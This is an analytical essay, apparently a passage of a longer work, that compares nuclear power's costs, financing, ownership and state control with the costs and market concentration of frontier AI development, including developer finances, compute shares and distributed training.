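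Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied these negotiations in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that radical schemes for control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's survival, but that this support can be tenuous and cynical. They also thought secrecy was probably harmful. Atomic energy had all the technical features that would have let an authority police it, but these gave neither government a reason to trust the other with the transition.

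The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded with a more modest aim. It let the five states that had already tested a nuclear bomb keep their weapons, and every other member promised not to acquire any. Members also kept their own reactors and enrichment plants, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit them to check that no fissile material has gone missing. Nearly every country has joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

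The treaty's effect is hard to measure, because states that don't want the bomb lose little by signing. Brazil and Argentina had already ended their rivalry and begun inspecting each other's plants before they joined in the 1990s. Iraq was a member throughout the 1980s but hid a weapons programme from inspectors visiting its declared sites. Its defeat in the Gulf War of 1991 exposed the programme, and the agency then gained wider inspection powers in countries that agreed to them. Membership probably restrains undecided governments, since it makes cheating riskier and reassures them about their neighbours, but it has not stopped determined ones.

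Inspection also depends on the technology. A government could hardly hide a plant the size of Oak Ridge, but centrifuge plants are easier to hide because they need much less space and power. Iran secretly built enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, which became public only in 2002 and 2009. Inspectors then monitored both sites for years. Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025, and in the following months inspectors could no longer verify how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was.

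## Who controls nuclear power

Nine states have nuclear weapons, but about thirty generate electricity from nuclear reactors. In the mid-1980s The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America* already counted 342 plants in 26 countries, including India, Pakistan and Yugoslavia. Reactors have spread further than bombs because a country can buy a reactor openly from a foreign supplier. But within most of these countries only a few organisations own reactors, and the usual explanation is the cost.

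### What a reactor costs

According to Grist, the utility Progress Energy told Florida's regulators in 2008 that two 1,100-megawatt reactors would cost $14 billion, or about $7 billion each ($6,400 a kilowatt). That was triple its estimate from little more than a year earlier. Transmission lines would have added $3 billion.

American homeowners pay roughly $3,500 a kilowatt for rooftop solar panels before subsidies, so a 5-kilowatt system costs about $17,500. One Florida reactor costs as much as 400,000 of these systems.

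Rooftop solar is more capital-intensive than a nuclear reactor. A reactor averages about 90 percent of its maximum output over a year and a rooftop system perhaps 15 percent. For each kilowatt of average output, the reactor costs about $7,100 and the panels about $23,000. Indivisibility keeps most actors out of nuclear power, because a reactor that is only three-quarters built generates nothing.

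The builder also pays interest for years before it has any electricity to sell. Suppose a reactor costs C before interest, and the builder borrows an equal part of C at the end of each of T years at an interest rate r:

cost at completion = (C/T) × ((1 + r)^T − 1) / r

For a reactor that costs $10 billion before interest, the formula gives:

| Construction time | Borrowing at 3 percent | Borrowing at 8 percent |
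|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $10.6 billion | $11.7 billion |
| 10 years | $11.5 billion | $14.5 billion |
| 15 years | $12.4 billion | $18.1 billion |

Governments can usually borrow more cheaply than companies, so a long delay does less damage to a state-owned project. Part of this advantage comes from making taxpayers bear the risk.

Recent Western nuclear projects have run late and over budget. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia expected two new reactors to cost about $14 billion and to start in 2016 and 2017. They started in 2023 and 2024 and cost about $35 billion with interest, or more than $15,000 a kilowatt. In 2016, the French utility EDF expected to spend £18 billion in 2015 prices on two larger reactors at Hinkley Point C in England, and to start the first in 2025. By January 2024, it expected to spend £31 billion to £35 billion in the same prices and to start the first reactor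 between 2029 and 2031.

### Whether experience makes reactors cheaper

If reactors became cheaper with experience, as solar panels have, more actors could eventually afford them. France should show this better than any other Western country, because it built 58 reactors of one basic type in under thirty years. But Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, found that the cost per kilowatt more than tripled between the first and last generations, after allowing for inflation. Construction also slowed:

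| Series | Size (megawatts) | Number built | Average construction time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 | 6 | 63 |
| CP1 | 900 | 18 | 65 |
| CP2 | 900 | 10 | 67 |
| P4 | 1,300 | 8 | 78 |
| P'4 | 1,300 | 12 | 90 |
| N4 | 1,500 | 4 | 126 |

EDF moved to larger reactors because it expected economies of scale. According to Grubler, more complicated building sites, longer construction and problems with new designs cost more than the larger components saved. In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), he called the result "negative learning by doing".

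Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) objected in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* that earlier studies covered only 26 percent of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010. They collected *overnight costs* for 349 reactors in seven countries. These costs leave out interest, as if each reactor had been built in one night. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

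Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) argued in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that leaving out interest hides one of the main risks of nuclear power. They put the cost of the French reactors at €83 billion before interest and €106 billion with it. Lovering and her colleagues had used a source that gave €73 billion because it also left out some engineering and labour costs. Koomey and his colleagues also argued that the small demonstration reactors of the 1950s, whose costs did fall, reveal little about modern ones. Since about 1970, costs had fallen only in South Korea, according to figures from its nuclear utility that had not been independently audited.

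The two sides describe costs in some of the same countries differently. *Not Dead Yet*, by the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear organisation where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, calls costs in West Germany, Canada and India fairly stable, whereas Koomey and colleagues count all three as increases. Lang, who is sympathetic to nuclear power, supports the critics on the direction of change. Lang's *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (2017) found that costs in seven countries switched from falling rapidly to rising rapidly in the late 1960s and 1970s, and considered the lost benefits substantial.

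Lovering and her colleagues have the better case on whether the cost increase was inevitable. Escobar-Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, found that French builders learned when they repeated a reactor of the same size and type. Their data came from the same source that Koomey and colleagues criticised, so their lower estimate of the overall increase is doubtful. Their finding about learning is more credible because it rests on comparisons between similar reactors and fits the fairly steady construction times of the three 900-megawatt series. If repetition lowers costs, nuclear power favours buyers that can order a dozen identical reactors, and few can do that without government backing.

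### The same reactors under different owners

France, the United States and South Korea all rely mainly on pressurised water reactors derived from American designs. The owners differ greatly between the three countries, so the physics of the reactors can't determine who owns them.

In France one state-owned utility, EDF, ordered and ran all 58 reactors. Grubler attributes the programme's speed to the very small number of people who made decisions. Most belonged to elite corps of state engineers, whose few hundred members moved between the ministry, EDF and the state's atomic research agency. EDF's head, Marcel Boiteux, recalled that engineers who suggested improvements were told to save them for the next series.

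Central control also let mistakes go uncorrected. In 1973 the commission that planned the programme forecast that France would use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430. François Mitterrand campaigned for president in 1981 promising to suspend new orders until the country had held a debate and a referendum. After he won, parliament debated the matter for two days and changed little.

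A 1946 law kept reactors in the United States in government hands, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own them under licence. By 1991 about a hundred utilities owned at least part of a reactor. Each group of owners chose its own supplier and engineers, and most plants differed from one another. Construction took 108 months on average in the American sample that Grubler cites, compared with 76 in France. Mergers have since concentrated the industry, and the largest company, Constellation, runs about a fifth of the country's 94 reactors.

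South Korea's nuclear industry is more like France's. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power runs every reactor, and its parent company is 51 percent state-owned. President Moon Jae-in cancelled planned reactors after his election in 2017, and his successor revived the industry in 2022. Because the state controls the only operator, an election can change the plans for every reactor in the country.

Ownership of nuclear reactors can change without any change to the reactors themselves, as happened in Britain. In 1996 the government sold the 15 newest state-built reactors to private investors and kept the older ones. It had to rescue the private company within a decade, and in 2008 it agreed to a takeover by EDF, which put the reactors under the French state's control.

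Reactors cost so much that a small organisation cannot own one by itself. The municipal utility of Dalton, Georgia, a city of about 34,000 people, owns 1.6 percent of Vogtle's new reactors. By pooling money with other owners, the utility gets a share of the electricity from reactors it could not build or run alone.

Foreign suppliers and their governments can also hold a veto over exports. Grubler reports that France's licence from the American company Westinghouse initially required US government approval before France could export reactors. French officials gave this as a reason to develop the N4, a wholly French reactor that no other country bought, but Grubler thinks France's atomic research agency mainly wanted to regain its influence.

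### Insurance, licences and captive customers

American utilities could own reactors only because the law limited their liability for accidents. In the 1950s private insurers would cover no more than $60 million for an accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million. Reactor owners now share the cost of claims up to a cap of about $16 billion.

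That cap is low compared with the cost of the worst accidents. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at ¥23.4 trillion, roughly $160 billion. Japanese law set no limit on the liability of the operator, TEPCO, but TEPCO could not pay. The government supplied the money and in 2012 took a majority of the company's voting shares. Whether or not the law caps liability, the state ends up insuring the largest losses, so it has a reason to supervise reactors closely.

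The state controls nuclear power mainly through licensing. An American reactor needs a federal licence to operate, and the regulator can order it to shut down. Getting approval also costs a small company about as much as it costs a large one. NuScale, an American designer of small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million to win approval of its first design.

American licensing also gave local opponents a way to block a finished plant, and French opponents had nothing comparable. The Shoreham reactor on Long Island cost about $6 billion, but the county and state governments refused to take part in the evacuation plan that its licence required. In 1989 the utility agreed to close the reactor, which had never operated commercially, and sold the plant to the state for one dollar.

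A utility with a regulated monopoly can pay for a reactor because its customers can't switch to another supplier. State regulators set prices that cover the utility's approved costs plus a profit. In 2009, Georgia went further by letting its main utility charge customers for the cost of financing the Vogtle reactors during construction. Floridians also paid towards two reactors planned by Progress Energy, but the company's new owner cancelled them in 2013 before building either.

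Since the 1990s many American states have opened electricity generation to competition, and nobody has completed a new reactor for those markets. The United States has finished three reactors this century. Two are at Vogtle, whose owners have captive customers, and the third belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation. Britain had to offer EDF a guaranteed price for 35 years to get Hinkley Point C built. For the next plant, Sizewell C, the government became the largest shareholder in 2025.

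### Hayes's authoritarian state

The environmentalist Denis Hayes wrote in *Rays of Hope* (1977) that more nuclear plants "must lead society toward authoritarianism", and that relying on them safely as the main source of energy might be possible only in a totalitarian state. In Winner's terms, he was claiming that nuclear power requires a political arrangement outside the plant.

Hayes reasoned that reactors, fuel shipments and power lines are attractive targets for sabotage, and that a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Governments would therefore need a paramilitary nuclear police force and would infiltrate every dissident organisation. Without these precautions, a disaster would eventually make the public demand even harsher ones. A remote technical elite would gain power, and the money already spent would make it impossible to abandon nuclear power.

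Hayes's main prediction was wrong. In the mid-1980s, according to The Wilson Quarterly, reactors supplied about half the electricity in France and Belgium and more than 40 percent in Finland and Sweden. All four countries were still democracies forty years later. France's share rose to nearly 80 percent. Hayes could have answered that no country got most of its *energy* from nuclear power, since cars and boilers still burned oil and gas. But the dangers he described come from having many reactors and fuel shipments, and France has both.

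Some of Hayes's narrower predictions were more accurate. Britain has an armed police force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, that guards nuclear sites and materials. American rules already required barriers, alarms, surveillance and, when necessary, deadly force (Diamond, 1981). The French engineers Grubler describes also resemble the technical elite Hayes predicted. However, countries have been able to abandon nuclear power. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany shut its last three in 2023.

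The evidence on infiltration is mixed. *The Setting*, an introduction to the law review issue in which Diamond wrote, claimed that American authorities were already using surveillance and infiltration against nuclear "terrorists", broadly defined. In France, a detective firm working for EDF's security staff hacked the computer of a former Greenpeace campaign director. A court convicted EDF in 2011, and an appeal court cleared the company two years later. But police also infiltrate movements that have little to do with nuclear power. Mark Kennedy, a British undercover officer, spent seven years among environmental campaigners, and the case that exposed him concerned a protest at a coal plant.

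### Ayres and the plutonium economy

Russell Ayres made a more careful prediction than Hayes, because he made it depend on whether nuclear fuel was recycled. A reactor creates plutonium, but the plutonium is mixed with waste so radioactive that a thief would need massive lead containers to move it. Recycling separates the plutonium and puts it into new fuel, so factories and lorries would hold material that a few people could carry away and make into a bomb.

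Ayres (1975), in *Policing Plutonium*, argued that recycling plutonium would probably restrict civil liberties, both in preventing thefts and in responding to them. To prevent theft, the government would investigate workers' private lives and tap the telephones of suspected terrorists. If somebody stole plutonium, it might search a whole city without proper warrants and impose martial law. Judges who feared a catastrophe would find it hard to object. Ayres accepted that two decades of security at private nuclear plants had posed no serious threat to civil liberties, but wanted the government to consider these dangers before it allowed plutonium recycling.

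Some of the problems he described had already begun. The operator of a nuclear fuel plant in Oklahoma made workers take lie detector tests with questions about whether they belonged to the union or had talked to reporters. In 1974 Congress had let the government investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people with access to plutonium.

The United States never adopted recycling on a commercial scale, which was the condition for Ayres's forecast. President Ford called for a delay in recycling in 1976, and President Carter deferred it indefinitely in 1977. After India's 1974 nuclear test, both were worried mainly about the spread of nuclear weapons. President Reagan lifted the restriction in 1981, but uranium was cheap and no company went ahead. The absence of martial law in the United States is therefore not evidence against Ayres. Background checks did become routine at ordinary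 American reactors, so that part of his forecast did not depend on recycling.

France is a better test, because EDF has used recycled plutonium since 1987, eventually in more than twenty reactors. Lorries with armed police escorts carry the separated plutonium about 1,000 kilometres from Normandy to a fuel factory in the south. In February 2003 Greenpeace activists stopped one of the lorries, and that July the government extended official secrecy to information about such shipments. This was a real loss of public scrutiny, but much less than Ayres had feared.

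Ayres's forecast of what would follow a plutonium theft remains untested, because nobody is known to have stolen enough plutonium for a bomb from a civilian programme. After a series of attacks in Paris with guns and explosive vests in November 2015, France gave its police emergency powers, and they searched thousands of homes without a judge's warrant. Governments can respond to a frightening attack much as Ayres predicted, even when it doesn't involve plutonium.

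His condition may yet be met in the United States. In 2025 the Department of Energy invited companies to apply for surplus weapons plutonium to use as reactor fuel.

### Small reactors and AI companies

A *small modular reactor* usually produces less than 300 megawatts, and its makers hope to build most of it in a factory. This should reduce the entry cost and let builders learn by repetition. The smaller size also loses some economies of scale, so the cost per kilowatt may be higher until the factories have made many units.

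Early prices are high. NuScale and a group of small public utilities in the western United States planned a 462-megawatt plant in Idaho but cancelled it in November 2023, after its estimated cost reached $9.3 billion, or about $20,000 a kilowatt. Ontario approved four 300-megawatt reactors in 2025 at an expected C$20.9 billion. The first will cost about C$7.7 billion, including work that all four will share. Only a large utility or a government could pay that, and the province owns the buyer, Ontario Power Generation.

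State-owned companies operate all the small reactors already running in Russia and China. Some new designs also depend on scarce fuel. TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, planned to use uranium enriched further than ordinary reactor fuel, and Russia was the only commercial supplier. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, TerraPower delayed its first plant by at least two years.

AI companies have become a new source of money for nuclear power because their data centres need large amounts of electricity at all hours. Most of the electricity they can expect soon will come from existing plants:

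| Buyer and seller | Plant | Megawatts | State of the plant when they signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Talen, June 2025 | Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | 1,920 | Operating |
| Meta and Constellation, June 2025 | Clinton, Illinois | 1,121 | Operating |
| Microsoft and Constellation, September 2024 | Crane, formerly part of Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania | 835 | Closed since 2019, with a restart planned for 2027 |
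| Google and NextEra, October 2025 | Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 | Closed since 2020, with a restart planned for 2029 |
| Google, Kairos Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, August 2025 | Hermes 2, Tennessee | 50 | Not built, planned for 2030 |
| Meta and TerraPower, January 2026 | Up to eight reactors | 690 from the first two | Not built, first planned for 2032 |

Contracts of this kind promise a plant's owner an income for decades, which is part of what captive customers did for American utilities. The Clinton plant had depended on a state subsidy that ends in 2027, when Meta's payments will replace it. Such a contract is worth less for an unbuilt reactor, because the buyer usually pays only for electricity it receives and the developer still has to finance construction.

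The buyers get electricity but seldom gain control of the plant. Constellation, Talen and NextEra keep their reactors and operating licences. Regulators can also change the terms. In November 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected an arrangement to send more of Susquehanna's power directly to an Amazon data centre, partly because of its possible effects on other customers. The companies responded with the June 2025 contract, which will deliver the power through the public grid.

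## What frontier AI costs and how many developers can pay

AI developers can usually keep the cost of a model private, whereas American utilities have to tell their regulators what a new reactor will cost. The most careful public estimates are for models that are now several years old. For newer models, company accounts show total spending but not the cost of each model.

### The parts of the bill

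*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that OpenAI spent about $40 million on the final training run of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The figure covers electricity and the value that the hardware lost during the run, assuming that AI hardware loses about 28 percent of its value a year as better chips appear. Buying the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million.

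A developer that rents chips avoids that outlay. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were on average about twice as high as those based on the hardware's lost value, so renting GPT-4's hardware might have cost about $80 million. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, still own very little of the hardware they use.

Before the final run, developers carry out experiments, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of final runs with all the compute that three companies bought for research and development:

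| Company | Period | Research compute ($ million) | Share for final runs (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 5,000 | 9.6 |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 216 | 12.3 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 141 | 22.6 |

OpenAI's total comes from press reports, while MiniMax's and Z.ai's come from their IPO prospectuses. A follower might need fewer experiments than a leader because it can see what has already worked. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

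Staff are also expensive. For GPT-4 and three other large models, Cottier and colleagues estimate that pay for researchers and engineers, including shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total development cost. OpenAI listed 25 contributors to GPT-3 in 2020 and 284 to GPT-4.

These estimates leave out data and data-centre buildings. Developers get much of their training text from the public web at little cost, but in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Common industry estimates put a one-gigawatt data centre, including its chips, at around $50 billion. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs. At $50 billion per gigawatt, those facilities would cost nearly $100 billion to build.

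### From millions to billions

Between 2016 and 2023, the cost of the final training run for the most compute-intensive models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. Cottier and colleagues calculated that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027 if this growth continued.

Outsiders can't check that forecast directly, because the developers of the leading closed models no longer publish the size of their training runs. But a rough estimate is possible for OpenAI. Epoch AI expects the company to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount in 2025. About half of its compute went to research and development in 2025. If that share is unchanged, and a tenth of the research compute still goes to final training runs, those runs will cost about $2.5 billion in 2026, spread over several models. The largest could therefore plausibly cost $1 billion, though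 both proportions may have changed.

The final training run has become a poor guide to what a developer spends. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that OpenAI used a smaller final run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. But OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it had to publish accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts the figure for all of 2025 at $7.33 billion, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses. A newcomer with few customers would need less compute to serve them, but it would still have to match the leaders' research.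 Competing at the frontier therefore probably costs many billions of dollars a year, even if no single training run costs that much.

### The argument for natural monopoly

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, because training is a large fixed cost and each answer then costs little. A developer can also adapt one model to many industries, which is cheaper than several companies each training a model for a single industry.

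They considered network effects minor by comparison, although users' conversations can help a developer improve its model. Scarce data, chips and experienced engineers would add to the leaders' advantage. They expected a concentrated market at the frontier and intense competition behind it, where developers need less compute and more people have the necessary skills.

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 support the point about fixed costs. According to documents that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and Jacobs reported in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, the company spent $19.2 billion on research and development and $7.5 billion on delivering its products. If a second developer took half of OpenAI's customers and had to do as much research, the two together would spend $45.9 billion to serve the same customers that OpenAI had served for $26.7 billion.

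The same accounts give reason to doubt that variable costs are low, since OpenAI spent 57 percent of its $13.1 billion revenue on delivering its products. Copying a finished program costs almost nothing, but every answer from an AI model uses chips and electricity. A large AI developer therefore has a smaller cost advantage than a large software company, and the advantage shrinks as customers give the models longer tasks.

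### Whether revenue keeps pace

In the entry model, a natural monopoly can still support several firms, and the number of firms stays the same if the market and the fixed cost grow by the same factor. The number of frontier developers should therefore depend on whether revenue grows as fast as the cost of developing a competitive AI model.

So far it has grown faster:

| | Earlier ($ billion) | Later ($ billion) | Growth |
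|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue, 2024 to 2025 | 3.7 | 13.1 | 3.5 times |
| OpenAI's research and development, 2024 to 2025 | 7.8 | 19.2 | 2.5 times |
| Anthropic's revenue, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 1.16 | 16.3 | 14 times |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, same periods | 2.33 | 8.95 | 3.8 times |

The OpenAI rows depend on the leaked documents. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company spent $34 billion in 2025. The rows agree with that figure, but the report and the documents may have the same origin.

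OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was about 4.3 times as high in 2025 as in 2024. If OpenAI's research budget is a fair guide to the cost of competing, that cost rose by a factor of 2.5. Under the entry model, these changes mean that a market with room for three developers in 2024 would have had room for four in 2025. This estimate is crude, since OpenAI may spend much more on research than a rival would need to, but it suggests that the market was not yet forcing developers out.

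It is less certain whether the trend will last. Anthropic made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, but its revenue growth slowed from about 140 percent that quarter to about 45 percent in the third. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter. But *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion, based on the company's statements to investors. OpenAI also told investors in September that its revenue was running at about $70 billion a year, then lowered the figure to about $50 billion in October. Such run rates project a short period over a whole year and are less trustworthy than audited accounts.

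Developers also have to commit to costs before they know their revenue. Since the end of 2025, Anthropic has promised $417 billion for computing under contracts that last up to 20 years, and it must pay much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said misjudging the growth of demand by one year could bankrupt the company.

### Developers near the frontier

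The five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025 were all American. Epoch AI measures each one's capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a common AI chip, that would provide the same computing power:

| Developer | H100 equivalents | Share of the five (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16 |
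| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10 |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for these shares is about 2,220, the same as for 4.5 firms of equal size. The estimates are uncertain, particularly for Google and Meta, which also use their chips for advertising, cloud customers and other work.

Chinese developers come close to the frontier with much less compute, so compute doesn't measure the quality of a model. Several of these developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Perhaps three American companies compete for first place, with two more American companies and several Chinese ones not far behind. If we count governments instead of companies, there are only two controllers, the United States and China.

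The lead changes quickly. GPT-4 had no clear equal for about a year after its release. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that OpenAI gained ground in 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, and that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September to counter it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thought that Anthropic had struggled over the summer but that Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available. This is one commentator's view, and the ranking depends on the task.

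Revenue gives firmer evidence that a leader can lose its position. OpenAI had nearly three times Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.8 billion to OpenAI's $10 billion. Part of the gap is due to accounting, because Anthropic counts as revenue the fees it pays to cloud companies that resell Claude. These fees were about a sixth of its revenue in the first half of the year, so Anthropic would still be ahead without them. Vipra and Korinek had expected the first companies in the market to have a strong advantage, but only if they kept investing heavily. Anthropic overtook OpenAI even though OpenAI did invest heavily.

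### Competition, consolidation or subsidy

Customers have a choice of developer, but some developers depend on investors' money. OpenAI's loss in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded its revenue, so it can continue only with outside funding, such as the $122 billion it raised in March. Google and Meta can pay for AI research from their advertising profits.

Anthropic depends less on continuing subsidy. By June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. It then raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Belfield (2024) had argued in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no start-up would be able to afford future frontier training runs, leaving them to the largest technology companies and their partners.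 Anthropic, founded in 2021, entered frontier development as one of those partners and now has substantial funds of its own.

Counting the rivals overstates how independent they are. Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and Amazon about $18 billion, and both have promised more. They also rent it chips, resell its models and develop competing ones. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If one of them withdrew, Anthropic might find other customers fairly quickly, but replacing the chips would take much longer.

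Consolidation is more visible in compute than in models. SpaceXAI, the developer that Elon Musk founded as xAI, has rented an entire data centre and part of another to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) illustrates where this could lead. If OpenAI and Anthropic use 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's supply triples, they will use about 80 percent within five years.

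The deal also shows that a developer can recover part of its entry cost. SpaceXAI can earn money from data centres it doesn't need, but not from failed experiments or models that nobody uses now. As long as other developers want the chips, a developer loses less by leaving the market than the owner of a half-built reactor would. But if demand for AI fell, every developer would try to rent out its spare capacity at the same time.

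The market in late 2026 is best described as real competition among a few developers, at least one of which could not continue without investors. Vipra and Korinek's forecast of one or a few producers has come true, but it was broad enough to cover both a monopoly and the present rivalry. If investors lost confidence, OpenAI would be in more danger than Google, and the market could lose a leading developer without any change in the technology.

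### Spending to stay ahead

Developers have a strong reason to keep spending more. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* points out that a model of fixed quality soon loses its advantage because others catch up. Companies therefore have to keep improving their models or offer something else, such as better integration with customers' software. Most of the cost of a better model is research and training, which are fixed costs, so Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs predicts that a larger market will lead to more spending instead of more firms.

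Developers' plans fit the theory. OpenAI expects to spend about as much on research compute by 2028 as it raised in March 2026, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*. Anthropic is willing to slow down only if the whole industry does. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow development of more capable models, but the company's prospectus describes using AI to improve AI as necessary to keep up with rivals.

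The developers' accounts fit less well with the idea that spending keeps pace with the market, which would keep the ratio of spending to revenue roughly constant. OpenAI spent $2.11 on research and development for each dollar of revenue in 2024 and $1.47 in 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute fell from about $2 per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 cents a year later. These ratios may have fallen only because developers pay for capacity before the revenue arrives, in which case Anthropic's new contracts will push its ratio up again. So far, competition over quality has raised the entry cost enormously, but not as fast as the market has grown.

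Competition also raises the price of compute. The hourly price of using an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. A newcomer therefore has to buy more compute than earlier entrants did and pay more for each unit.

The cost of competing may level off if AI doesn't greatly accelerate economic growth, although at an amount that very few companies could pay. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, they can keep quadrupling their capacity only if that spending more than doubles every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only with such an acceleration in growth.

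### Training in many places

A developer can stop training early and still have a working model, so AI is technically more divisible than nuclear power. However, few customers will pay for a model much worse than the best. Many small participants could share the expense of one large training run by each contributing a few chips, but the chips would have to exchange a great deal of data.

In the usual training method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on a different part of the data. Each group calculates how every weight should change, and the groups average their changes before the next step. For a model with 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, the changes take up 20 gigabytes. A data-centre link carrying 400 gigabits a second sends them in 0.4 seconds. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second takes about 27 minutes, so sending the data for a run of 100,000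 steps would take five years.

Researchers at Google DeepMind reduced this problem in 2023 with a method called DiLoCo, in which each group takes hundreds of steps on its own before sharing its changes. The company Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100 chips across three continents. By early 2026, another team had used a similar approach to train Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights.

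Both runs used far less computation than frontier runs. Training takes roughly six calculations for each weight, for every *token*, a short piece of text. INTELLECT-1 was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² calculations, and Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³. According to Belfield, GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵, about 330 times as many as INTELLECT-1 and 40 times as many as Covenant-72B. Developers have since carried out much larger runs.

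Each participant must still hold the whole model, even when participants share changes less often. Training takes about 16 bytes of memory for each weight, so a model with a trillion weights needs 16 terabytes, or 200 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Participants could split the model between them, but they would have to exchange intermediate results within every training step, which is impractical over slow connections. Even for INTELLECT-1, contributors supplied eight-H100 servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each.

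Large companies can spread a training run over several sites more easily because they can connect their own data centres with fast fibre. Google trained Gemini Ultra this way, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres. This helps a company that can't get enough electricity in one place, but the company still has to pay for all the chips.

Belfield acknowledges that better distributed training would weaken his case for controlling AI through large data centres. It would do less to help volunteers compete with the leading developers, because the final training run uses less than half of the compute needed to develop a model. Volunteers would also need to run experiments to work out what to train, and need researchers to design them.

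## Whether cheaper training spreads control of AI

A developer that can't afford to train a model as good as today's best can wait for the cost to fall. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report that training a program to classify photographs with 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also report that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. But training also gets cheaper for the leading developers, so others may or may not catch up.

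### The access effect and the performance effect

*Compute efficiency* is the AI performance a developer gets per dollar of training computation. It rises when better chips do more calculations per dollar and when better algorithms need fewer calculations for the same result. Pilz and colleagues write this as:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the developer's investment in dollars, f_h converts dollars into calculations, and f_a converts calculations into performance. Both functions improve over time.

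An improvement that makes training cheaper has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance, so every developer can achieve more, including the one with the most money.

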